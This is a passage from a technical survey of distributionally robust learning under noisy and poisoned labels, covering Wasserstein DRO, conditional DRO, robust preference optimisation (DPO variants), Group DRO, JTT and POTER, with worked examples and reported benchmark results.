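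Class-dependent noise moves the threshold. If users report 1% of legitimate mail as spam and fail to report 20% of spam, $p$ exceeds one half when $\tilde p$ exceeds 0.405. Users label a message with $\tilde p=0.45$ as legitimate more often than not, yet it is spam with probability 0.56. The developer needs the two error rates to correct for this. They can be estimated from the noisy labels if some kinds of message are certainly spam and others certainly legitimate, since $\tilde p$ then has a maximum of $1-\rho_+$ and a minimum of $\rho_-$. Without that assumption, several explanations fit the same data. If $\tilde p$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the labels may all be correct and every kind of message ambiguous, or some kinds may be certainly spam and others certainly legitimate, with users mislabeling 10% of legitimate mail and 20% of spam.

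When the error rates depend on the message, even assuming $\rho_++\rho_-<1$ isn't enough to tell wrong labels from right ones. Suppose users label 40% of the copies of a newsletter as spam. Perhaps 40% of the recipients never subscribed and the labels are right, or perhaps everyone subscribed and 40% pressed the wrong button. Both explanations satisfy the assumption, and they produce the same data at any sample size. Wrong labels don't change the best unrestricted filter, though, if every message has a definite true label and both rates stay below one half everywhere, because most of the labels for each kind of message are then right.

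Several labels per message provide more information. Suppose three annotators err at fixed rates $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, all below one half, and independently of one another. Annotators $i$ and $j$ then agree on a share $a_{ij}$ of the messages, where

$$2a_{ij}-1=(1-2e_i)(1-2e_j).$$

The three agreement rates determine the three error rates. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the messages, the annotators' error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. But if all three give a misleading newsletter the same wrong label, the calculation underestimates their error rates.

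### Letting the opponent change labels at a price

*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) lets the opponent change the labels as well as the messages, whereas the Wasserstein sets for linear filters described earlier kept the labels fixed. The distance between two labelled messages is $\|x'-x\|$, plus $\kappa$ if the labels differ, where $\kappa$ now represents the developer's trust in the labels.

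As before, duality replaces the opponent's budget with a price $\lambda$ per unit of distance, so a label change costs him $\lambda\kappa$. If $\lambda$ is at least $\|w\|_*$, moving the features never pays, with either label. (If $\lambda$ is smaller, he can gain without limit by moving a message far enough.) That leaves him two choices for a message with margin $m$. He can accept its loss with the given label, or take its loss with the opposite label and pay the price:

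$$\psi=\max\big(\ell(m),\ \ell(-m)-\lambda\kappa\big).$$

Training minimises $\lambda\rho$ plus the average of these terms over $w$ and $\lambda\geq\|w\|_*$, which is a convex problem. For the logistic loss the two losses differ by exactly the margin,

$$\ell(-m)-\ell(m)=\log\frac{1+e^{m}}{1+e^{-m}}=m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi=\ell(m)+\max(0,\,m-\lambda\kappa).$$

A message with a margin of 3 has a loss of 0.049 with its given label and 3.049 with the opposite one. If the penalty for changing a label is 1, the opponent changes it, and the message contributes 3.049 − 1 = 2.049. With a penalty of 2 it contributes 1.049, and with a penalty of 3 or more the opponent leaves the label alone. The contribution falls as the margin grows towards the penalty and rises beyond it, so there is no benefit in a margin larger than the penalty.

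The minimisation over $\lambda$ sets a margin threshold, $\lambda\kappa$. A small increase in $\lambda$ adds $\rho$ per unit to the objective and subtracts $\kappa$ per unit from the term for each message whose margin exceeds this threshold. The best $\lambda$ therefore leaves at most a share $\rho/\kappa$ of the messages above the threshold, which is also the share of labels the opponent could change with his whole budget. For example, suppose ten messages have margins of 3, the filter has $\|w\|_*=1$, and $\rho=0.1$. With $\kappa=1$ the opponent can change one label in ten and raise the average loss by 0.3, while moving features would raise it by only 0.1. With $\kappa=5$ he can change only 2% of the labels, which would raise the loss by 0.06, so he moves features instead.

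If $\kappa$ is at least as large as the norm of every message, then $m\leq\|w\|_*\|x\|\leq\lambda\|x\|\leq\lambda\kappa$, so no margin can exceed $\lambda\kappa$. The method then reduces to logistic regression with the usual norm penalty. A developer who isn't worried about mislabelling can set $\kappa=\infty$, as *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* does. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) keeps $\kappa$ finite in a version that also defends against adversarial changes to the inputs.

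One can also cap the number of label changes directly. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, describe a robust SVM by Bertsimas and co-authors in which at most $\Gamma$ training labels may be wrong and each input may move by a limited distance. The developer specifies a number of label errors instead of choosing $\kappa$ and $\rho$, but label changes and feature changes then have separate limits rather than a shared one.

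Treating a label change as a finite distance also affects bounds on the error rate. To cause an error on a correctly classified message, the opponent either moves it to the boundary or changes its label, whichever uses less of his budget. In the earlier example, with ten distances from 0.1 to 1.0 and an average budget of 0.06, he could cause errors on 30% of the messages by moving messages alone. If a label change counts as a distance of 0.15, he moves the nearest message and uses the rest of his budget to change labels, which raises the worst-case error to 43%.

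### Confidence in correct labels and the pull of wrong ones

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training labels are wrong, the correctly labelled sample lies within a distance $\varepsilon\kappa$ of the training sample. A set of radius $\varepsilon\kappa$ therefore contains it, and the worst-case risk bounds the average loss on it. But the opponent never chooses that sample, because he only changes labels that match the filter's predictions. The method therefore limits the filter's confidence in those labels but doesn't reduce the influence of labels that contradict its predictions. In the earlier sample of ten, the mislabelled message has a margin of about $-2.95$ and keeps its full loss of 3.0, so it influences the filter as much as it would under ordinary logistic regression.

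With the ramp loss in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020), only examples with margins between 0 and 1 contribute to the gradient. An example whose label the classifier firmly contradicts has a negative margin, so it has no effect. This fits the "remarkable resilience" to flipped labels that the paper reports from its experiments.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues tested their method with $\kappa=1$ on three medical and radar datasets and three pairs of handwritten digits. Averaged over 100 trials, its accuracy was 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points higher than that of ordinary regularised logistic regression on all six. The largest gain was in telling fives from sixes, where accuracy rose from 95.7% to 96.7%. On the radar data, $\kappa=1$ gave better results than $\kappa=\infty$ at every sufficiently small radius, which they attribute to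 its allowance for uncertain labels. However, they flipped no labels, so the experiments support the method as a regulariser but do not test its resistance to wrong labels.

In a simulation with ten features, 100 training examples and $\kappa=1$, a radius of 0.1 or more drove the weights to about zero. The classifier then gave every example a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. Minimax risk classifiers similarly become equivalent to a coin toss when their intervals are too wide.

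### Estimating the true label first

*Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, Yi and Wang, 2024) estimates the probability of each possible true label, given the input and its annotators' labels, and centres the set on this estimate instead of the recorded labels. The opponent may change only this conditional probability, within a Wasserstein radius.

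The estimate comes from Bayes's rule, which multiplies the classifier's probability for each class by the probability that annotators would give the observed labels to an example of that class. Suppose users mislabel 1% of legitimate mail and 20% of spam, and a user labels a message "legitimate" when the filter gives it a 90% probability of being spam. The products are $0.9\times0.2=0.18$ for spam and $0.1\times0.99=0.099$ for legitimate mail, so the probability that the message is spam is $0.18/(0.18+0.099)$, or about 0.65.

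The next question is when to act on such an estimate. Let $q$ be the estimated probability of spam, $r$ the share of probability that the opponent may shift to the other label, and $h$ the probability with which the classifier answers "spam". If $h$ is above one half, he shifts $r$ towards "legitimate", and the expected 0-1 loss is

$$(q-r)(1-h)+(1-q+r)\,h.$$

This falls as $h$ rises if $q-r$ is above one half. The best answer is therefore "spam" if $q>\tfrac12+r$, "legitimate" if $q<\tfrac12-r$, and a coin toss in between. To be chosen, a label must therefore be at least $(\tfrac12+r)/(\tfrac12-r)$ times as probable as the other, which is 1.5 times for $r=0.1$. The message above has a ratio of 1.8, so it gets the pseudo-label "spam" even though its recorded label is "legitimate". If the filter had given it only an 80% probability of being spam, the ratio would be 1.2 in favour of "legitimate",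 and it would get no pseudo-label.

The training procedure of Guo and colleagues alternates between labels and classifiers:

1. Train two networks on the majority label of each image for 20 to 30 passes through the data.
2. Treat the images with the lowest losses as correctly labelled, keeping a share equal to one minus the estimated noise rate. Count how often annotators give each label to each class.
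3. Combine these counts with each network's predictions to estimate the probabilities of the true labels.
4. Give an image a pseudo-label if its most probable class beats the runner-up by the required factor, and leave out the other images for this round.
5. Train each network on the worst case around the other network's pseudo-labels, update the price of a label change, and return to step 3.

In step 5, one budget covers all the images, so the opponent uses it on the images where the network is most confident, as in logistic regression.

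The theory fits this procedure loosely. The networks train with cross-entropy, with probabilities clipped to between 0.01 and 0.99. Under the two-class theorem, an outright label is optimal for that loss only if $q\geq0.99+r$, which is impossible once $r$ exceeds 0.01. For smaller $q$, the best answer is usually a probability of about $q-r$. Step 4 instead uses a preset factor based on the calculation for the 0-1 loss. The counts in step 2 also depend only on the class, even when the noise depends on the image. The ambiguity set has to cover this difference, but no theorem guarantees that its radius is large enough to include the true probabilities.

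Guo and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They simulated five annotators whose errors depended on the image, and gave each training image one label from an annotator picked at random. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. "Best alternative" is the highest accuracy among the twelve other noise-handling methods they tried, and the method that achieved it varies by row.

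| Dataset and noise rate | Recorded labels | Best alternative | Conditional DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, about 20% | 80.9 | 85.4 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-10, about 35% | 76.1 | 82.0 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-10, about 50% | 69.7 | 81.3 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100, about 20% | 51.0 | 58.7 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-100, about 35% | 44.8 | 53.1 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-100, about 50% | 38.5 | 49.0 | 54.2 |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 1.5 points as the noise rate rose from 20% to 50%. Ordinary training on clean labels reached 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and 58.8% on CIFAR-100. Conditional DRO beat that CIFAR-100 result with 20% of the labels wrong, so some of the gain must come from something other than repairing labels, such as training two networks or penalising overconfidence.

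The lead was smaller on labels from real annotators. It was 1.0 points on CIFAR-10N and 0.8 on CIFAR-100N, which are the same photographs with human labels. It was 1.1 points on Animal-10N and 0.1 on LabelMe, though the LabelMe difference is well within the standard errors. Guo and colleagues also varied the radius on the simulated data. Accuracy was relatively low with a radius near zero and dropped again when the radius became too large, so the worst-case step contributes something beyond the pseudo-labels.

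### Swapped preferences

Developers of language models often collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one people preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns training on these pairs into classification. It measures how much more the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen, relative to a fixed reference model, than that of the rejected answer. The margin $M$ is this difference times a constant, and DPO minimises the logistic loss $\ell(M)$. If a label is flipped, so that the rejected answer is recorded as the preferred one, $M$ becomes $-M$.

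If a share $\eta$ of the pairs are swapped at random, the expected loss on a pair with true margin $M$ is

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(M)+\eta\,\ell(-M)=\ell(M)+\eta M.$$

Random swaps thus act as a penalty on large margins. rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, takes an assumed swap rate $a$ and removes the penalty by minimising $\ell(M)-\frac{a}{1-2a}M$. If $a$ equals $\eta$, the expected loss is $\ell(M)$ again. The correction works on average over many pairs, but a model flexible enough to memorise each pair can lower this loss without limit by fitting the swapped pairs too.

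Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, add a penalty where rDPO subtracts one. Their opponent may swap each pair with a probability of up to $\rho$, so the worst-case loss is

$$\ell(M)+\rho\max(0,M).$$

In Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues' method, the opponent has one budget for all the examples, and the penalty starts when the margin reaches the threshold for flipping a label. In TPO, each pair has its own limit, so the penalty starts at a margin of zero. The loss is lowest at a margin of $M=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, whereas plain DPO always favours a larger margin. For $\rho=0.1$, this margin is 2.2, and the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 90%. This is the hedged answer $q-r$ from conditional DRO, with $q=1$ because TPO takes the recorded preference as its centre and does not estimate the true label.

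Dr. DPO (Wu et al., 2025) weights each pair in proportion to $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a setting, so pairs with high losses count for less. Although its name refers to DRO, it uses the favourable reweighting of robust statistics. The table shows how strongly a recorded pair pushes its own margin up under each method, with $a=\rho=0.2$ and $\tau=1$. The figures for Dr. DPO omit a factor common to all pairs.

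| Method | Pair with margin 3 | Pair with margin −3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| rDPO | 0.38 | 1.29 |
| TPO | −0.15 | 0.95 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A pair with margin $-3$ may be swapped, or it may be correct but hard for the model to fit. DPO and TPO give it nearly full weight in the gradient. rDPO gives it even more weight and relies on the correct pairs to cancel the effect of the swapped ones. Dr. DPO gives it almost no weight, whether or not it is swapped.

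TPO adds its penalty to the one that random swaps already create. For a clear preference, the best margin is $\log\frac{1-s}{s}$ with $s=\eta+(1-\eta)\rho$, as long as $s$ is below one half. With 40% of the pairs swapped ($\eta=0.4$) and $\rho=0.2$, $s$ is 0.52 and the best margin is zero, so training favours neither answer.

Jian and Yang ran their own tests of the three methods and plain DPO on the language model LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct. For TPO they used only the preference penalty, leaving out the full method's prompt perturbation and group reweighting. The model wrote eight completions for the opening of each short social-media text, and a reward model that scored fear and anger, rather than a person, chose the best and worst to form a pair. Jian and Yang then swapped the preferred and rejected completions in 10% to 40% of the training pairs and measured accuracy on clean pairs. They chose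 which pairs to swap either at random or by the largest difference in reward.

All the methods got worse as the swap rate rose. With random swaps, rDPO did best, while TPO generally beat DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. When the swaps targeted the pairs with the largest reward differences, Dr. DPO did well at low rates and TPO was the most accurate at higher ones. Jian and Yang suggest that TPO's limit on large margins may explain this.

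The tuning limited rDPO at the higher swap rates, because Jian and Yang tried assumed rates of only 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, although the true rate went up to 0.4. With a true rate of 0.4 and an assumed one of 0.2, the correction lowers the unwanted penalty only from $0.4M$ to $0.33M$. They also chose every method's settings on clean validation pairs, which a developer with unreliable preference data may not have.

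In a separate test, they left the training pairs unswapped and changed the preferences after training, from a reward that was 80% fear to one that was 80% anger. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model half the size, DPO had an average accuracy of 82.9% on the new preferences and Dr. DPO 82.2%. TPO's preference penalty alone gave 83.3%, but the gain over DPO was smaller than DPO's standard deviation across three runs, and the penalty lowered accuracy on the original preferences from 86.9% to 85.6%. Perturbing the prompts alone gave 85.0% on the new preferences and the full method 85.4%, so most of TPO's protection against changed preferences came from perturbing the prompts, which leaves the labels unchanged.

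## Worst-group training when some labels are wrong

Correcting labels can improve a classifier on average and still leave it poor on a small group. If the developer knows which group each training example belongs to, the ambiguity set can consist of all mixtures of the groups. With $P_1,\dots,P_m$ as the distributions of the $m$ groups, the set is

$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gP_g:\ q_g\geq0,\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g=1\Big\}.$$

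Under a mixture, a filter's expected loss is the average of its losses on the groups, weighted by the $q_g$. An average never exceeds its largest member, and the opponent reaches that value by putting all the weight on one group, so

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}R_Q(f)=\max_g R_{P_g}(f).$$

This set needs no radius, unlike the version of DRO in which Hu and colleagues tied the weights within classes. In the newsletter example, filter A has a worst-case error of 30% and filter B has one of 10%. Filter B's error stays at or below 10% however the proportions of letters and newsletters change, as long as the mail within each group stays the same.

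### Group DRO and the need for regularisation

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained neural networks to minimise the highest group loss, a method called Group DRO. Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, each with the same probability, and draw a training example from it.
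2. Compute the network's loss $\ell$ on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{a\ell}$, where $a$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight.

With two groups at equal weight and $a=0.1$, a loss of 3 raises a group's weight from 0.50 to 0.57, while a loss of 0.1 leaves it almost unchanged. Weight builds up gradually on the groups with high losses. An earlier algorithm switched to the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that for convex losses their own method's error shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

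They built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Its 4,795 training images consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. A network that classifies by background alone gets 95% of them right. On CelebA the task was again to recognise blond hair, and the smallest of the four groups was blond men, with 1,387 training photographs. The table gives average and then worst-group test accuracy, in per cent, for a ResNet-50.

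| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 / 21.3 | 96.6 / 84.6 | 95.8 / 37.8 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |

With the standard penalty on large coefficients, every network fitted its training images almost perfectly. Group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA, as the theory of overparameterised models predicts. It still gained 17 points on Waterbirds, so the prediction isn't exact for a real network. A penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength, or a single pass through the data, stopped the networks from fitting all the training images. ERM then fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare ones, but Group DRO did not.

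Small groups also overfit more. With the strong penalty, Group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. After a wider search over settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, and later researchers compare their results with these figures. Sampling every group equally often, with no opponent, gave 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA.

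Worst-group training can still help when the groups aren't exactly right. In one CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they trained with the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM.

### Guessing the minority from the errors

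Labelling the group of every training example is expensive, so several methods estimate the groups instead. They rely on the assumption that a simple network fits the majority first and gets the minority wrong. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduced the simplest of these methods, JTT. It trains a network by ERM for a limited number of passes, collects the training examples that the network misclassifies, and trains a new network on data in which those examples are repeated many times.

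JTT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% for a well-tuned ERM network to 86.7%, and on CelebA from 47.2% to 81.1%. CVaR reached only 75.9% and 64.4%. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to CVaR choosing its examples afresh at every step. When they recomputed JTT's list every 10 passes instead of keeping it fixed, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%.

Replacing each image on the list with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the list works because of the groups it contains rather than the particular images. The method still depends on some group labels, because Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with known groups. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA.

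### How wrong labels mislead both approaches

JTT repeats the examples that DORO would discard, which is right only if they are rare and not mislabelled. Liu and colleagues report that JTT's list for Waterbirds contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and that these made up 19.1% of the list. That works out at 49 of about 257 images. If one label in ten were flipped at random and the first network's predictions stayed the same, about 454 images that it had classified correctly would join the list because their labels were now wrong. Two thirds of the list would then be mislabelled, and correctly labelled waterbirds on land would make up only 6%.

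Wrong labels cause problems even when the groups are known, because the label is part of each group's definition. Flipping a tenth of the Waterbirds labels moves about 350 landbirds on land into the group recorded as "waterbird on land", where only about 50 genuine members remain, so seven in eight members of that group are mislabelled. A network that recognises birds correctly has a very high loss on this group, so Group DRO gives it more weight and pushes the network towards calling landbirds waterbirds. The developer can't avoid this by using the true groups, because identifying them requires the true labels.

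Wrong labels do less damage in some datasets. The task in Coloured MNIST is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below five, and colour is the misleading clue. A quarter of the labels are deliberately flipped, so a classifier that recognised every digit would score about 75%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 73.1%. Group sizes may explain part of the difference from Waterbirds, where only 5% of the waterbirds are on land. In Coloured MNIST, the rarer colour makes up a fifth of each class.

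### Weights from a small clean sample

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, propose a method called POTER that weights the training examples without using their losses. It needs a validation set with correct labels and known groups, and works as follows:

1. Choose reference examples from the validation set, usually those of the minority groups.
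2. Describe every image by the features of a network trained on other data.
3. Within each recorded class, find the cheapest way to move the probability on the training images onto the reference images, with squared distance between features as the cost.
4. For each training image, compute its potential $\pi_i$, the rate at which the total cost would rise if that image had more probability.
5. Give the image a weight proportional to $e^{-\pi_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a setting, then give both classes the same total weight and cap the largest weights.
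6. Train one network by ERM with these weights.

Suppose, for example, that the reference for "waterbird" puts half its probability on a water scene and half on a land scene, a squared distance of 1 apart. Of ten training images labelled "waterbird", eight match the water scene, one matches the land scene, and one is a mislabelled landbird at a squared distance of 4 from both. The water scene can take only half of the images' probability, so the surplus must move to the land scene. If the image on land has a potential of 0, each image on water has a potential of 1 and the landbird has a potential of 4. With $\tau=0.5$, the weights of the image on land, each image on water and the landbird are in the ratio 1 to 0.14 to 0.0003. The eight images on water together count about as much as the single image on land, and the landbird hardly counts.

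Distance alone would not have produced this balance, since nine of the ten images match a reference scene exactly. Jo and colleagues tested distance on Waterbirds by replacing POTER's potentials with the distance to the nearest reference images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7% with the same validation set. POTER's accuracy therefore depends on how it uses the clean examples, not only on having them.

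The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for the main noise experiment, which flipped training labels at random. AFR retrains a network's last layer with more weight on badly fitted examples. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours, then retrains the last layer. END selects examples based on a network's uncertainty.

| Method | Waterbirds, no flips | 10% | 30% | CelebA, no flips | 10% | 30% |
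|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 66.9 | 54.8 |
| JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 2.7 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 15.1 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 52.9 | 80.9 | 69.4 | 58.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

POTER beat KNN-RAD by 16.4 points on Waterbirds and 8.0 on CelebA at the highest noise rate. Its lead over END was only 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA, and the CelebA lead is well within the reported variation. Noise barely affects END's accuracy, though it starts lower on the original labels. Jo and colleagues took the figures for END and JTT from an earlier paper, so these two methods were not run under the same conditions as the others. On CivilComments, where toxic comments are rare in every group, POTER had no real lead at 30% noise. It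 scored 63.1%, compared with 63.3% for AFR and 62.9% for KNN-RAD.

### Noise concentrated in the minority groups

Jo and colleagues also tested flipping labels only in the minority groups, which are both mismatched groups on Waterbirds and blond men on CelebA. Even flipping 60% of these labels changes only about 144 labels on Waterbirds (3% of the total) and 0.5% of the labels on CelebA, so a check of the overall noise rate would hardly detect it. The table again gives worst-group accuracy.

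| Minority labels flipped | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | 88.1 | 72.6 | 17.9 | 7.5 |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.0 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| CelebA, KNN-RAD | 79.4 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 63.7 |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.6 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 84.8 |

KNN-RAD fails on Waterbirds because most of a mislabelled minority image's neighbours may also be mislabelled, and they outvote the correctly labelled ones. It was the only competitor in this test, so the results don't show how END or Group DRO would have done.

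POTER's reference also suits this kind of noise unusually well. A waterbird on land mislabelled "landbird" is compared with landbirds on water, so it differs from the reference in both bird and background. Under random flips, most images mislabelled "waterbird" show landbirds on land, which share their background with the usual reference of waterbirds on land. For their experiment with random flips, Jo and colleagues used a different reference, with equal numbers of matched and mismatched images in each class. A developer who doesn't know which kind of noise the data contain would have to choose between the two references.

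### How much depends on the clean validation set

The Waterbirds validation set is unusually informative because 599 of its 1,199 images come from the two minority groups, compared with only 240 images in the whole training set. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it on purpose to measure accuracy on rare groups more reliably, and they warn that tuning would be noisier on a skewed set. A random sample of the same size from the training distribution would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133.

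Jo and colleagues varied the reference on Waterbirds in several ways:

| Change to the reference | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (599 images) | 90.9 |
| A quarter of the images | 91.1 |
| A tenth of the images | 89.8 |
| 10% of its labels flipped | 87.9 |
| 30% of its labels flipped | 82.5 |
| Whole validation set, no group labels | 89.3 |

About 60 reference images worked nearly as well as 599. Wrong reference labels hurt performance more than having fewer images did, but the decline was gradual. With 30% of the labels flipped, about 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" were actually landbirds, because there are many more landbirds to mislabel. The last result depends on the balanced validation set, which contains minority images even when nobody marks them as such.

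These tests appear to use the original training labels, since the result with the unchanged reference is 90.9%, the same as in the experiment without added noise. They therefore don't show how POTER performs when training and validation labels are both unreliable, which is likely if the same people supplied them. Jo and colleagues also kept all other settings unchanged when they reduced the reference, so the full validation set could still have guided the choice of model.

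Training an ordinary network and then refitting only its last layer on the clean minority images would help separate the effect of POTER's method from that of the data it receives. Jo and colleagues include a method of this type, DFR, but their version refits on training examples, and they leave it out of the noise experiments. If refitting on the clean images did as well as POTER at 30% noise, most of POTER's advantage over the other methods would come from the validation set.

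### A guarantee for a single neuron

POTER's theorems describe how it computes its weights but don't cover the error of the trained classifier. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the loss itself for a much simpler model, a single neuron that computes $\sigma(w\cdot x)$. Here $\sigma$ is a fixed function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The groups are known, and an adversary may change the labels in any way.

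Let $w^*$ be the neuron with the lowest worst-case risk and $\mathrm{OPT}$ its mean squared loss on its worst group, measured on the corrupted labels. With enough examples from every group, the algorithm of Cao and colleagues finds, with high probability, a neuron $\hat w$ for which

$$\|\hat w-w^*\|_2^2\ \leq\ C\cdot\mathrm{OPT}+\epsilon.$$

The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the number of features $d$ or the number of groups $K$. The number of examples needed is of order $Kd/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the features have no heavy tails, so neurons with similar weights give similar outputs on average. The loss of $\hat w$ on each group is therefore also at most a constant times $\mathrm{OPT}$, plus a multiple of $\epsilon$. The theorem also assumes that, for any neuron, the features vary in every direction among the inputs that clearly activate it. Many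 well-behaved distributions, including the normal distribution, satisfy both conditions.

No polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the constant to 1. Even with one group and normally distributed features, coming within $\epsilon$ of the best neuron under arbitrary label noise takes time of order $d^{\,\mathrm{poly}(1/\epsilon)}$, according to hardness results that Cao and colleagues cite.

The restriction to squared loss matters for a classifier. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and an adversary flips a tenth of them in one group. Even perfect predictions have a squared loss of 0.1 on that group. A prediction on the wrong side of 0.5 has a squared loss of at least 0.25, so if the group's average loss is at most $0.1\,C'$ for some constant $C'$, at most a fraction $0.4\,C'$ of the predictions disagree with the labels. Once $C'$ reaches 2.5, this limit is 100% and rules nothing out. The theorem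 also requires $\sigma$ to keep rising at a minimum rate for positive inputs, which excludes the sigmoid used in logistic regression.

### Uncertainty inside each group

Group DRO protects against changes in the groups' proportions but assumes that each group stays the same. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives every group its own Wasserstein set, so the opponent can move the examples within each group as well as pick the mixture. A fixed penalty replaces the radius, as in the method of Sinha and colleagues. Each training round moves every example to increase its loss minus the penalty, raises the weights of the groups with the highest resulting losses, and then updates the network.

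Konti and colleagues tested this on census records of 47,621 people, predicting whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Race and income together defined six groups. All levels of education were equally common in the training data but kept their natural frequencies in the test data. The table gives mean percentages over ten runs, and "average" weights the six groups equally.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
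|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7 | 8.2 |
| Wasserstein DRO without groups | 51.7 | 2.9 |
| Group DRO | 69.5 | 56.1 |
| Group DRO with uncertainty inside groups | 71.5 | 61.3 |

The new method beat Group DRO by 5.2 points on the worst group, with standard deviations across runs of 6.1 points for the new method and 3.9 for Group DRO. In further tests, the share of people above an education threshold varied between 10% and 90%. The new method's worst-group accuracy stayed between 60% and 63%, while Group DRO's was around 40% to 45%. Random guessing would score 50% on every group, so even the new method leaves much room for improvement.

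The best penalty in the main test was 0.0001, the smallest value tried. A penalty this small hardly restrains the examples, so the number and size of the uphill steps probably limit their movement instead. This would also explain why the results changed little across the penalties tried. Konti and colleagues added no wrong labels to the data. If a group already contains mislabelled examples, moving them uphill keeps their losses high and gives the group even more weight, so the method offers no evident protection against the failure that label noise causes in Group DRO.

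## Deliberately poisoned training data

Most of the wrong labels discussed so far were random, whether real or simulated. A poisoner chooses the changes that do the most damage, and the right defence depends on which data they can change and by how much. One kind of attacker can alter every training example, but only slightly. For instance, they might run the software that processes all of a spam filter's training mail. Another kind can add a few examples, however extreme, but can't alter anyone else's. Adversarial training suits the first kind because it assumes that each example can change only within its own limit. Developers often start defending against the second kind by deleting outliers.

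### Small changes to every example

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, study an attacker who makes small changes to the inputs but leaves every label correct. Checking the labels by hand would find nothing wrong, and deleting all the altered examples might leave none to train on. They defend against this attack with adversarial training on the altered data, and give a short proof of why it can work.

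Let $x_i$ be a clean input and $\hat x_i$ its altered version, at most a distance $\rho$ away. Distance is symmetric, so $x_i$ is also within $\rho$ of $\hat x_i$. An opponent who starts from the altered input and may move it by up to $\rho$ can therefore restore the clean one. The worst loss he can cause is at least the loss there:

$$\ell(f;x_i,y_i)\ \leq\ \max_{\|x'-\hat x_i\|\leq\rho}\ \ell(f;x',y_i).$$

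Averaged over the examples, the ordinary loss on the clean data is at most the adversarial loss on the poisoned data. Adversarial training minimises the adversarial loss, so it lowers an upper bound on the clean loss, which is the one the developer cares about. Tao and colleagues state the same result for distributions, using the Wasserstein distance of order $p=\infty$.

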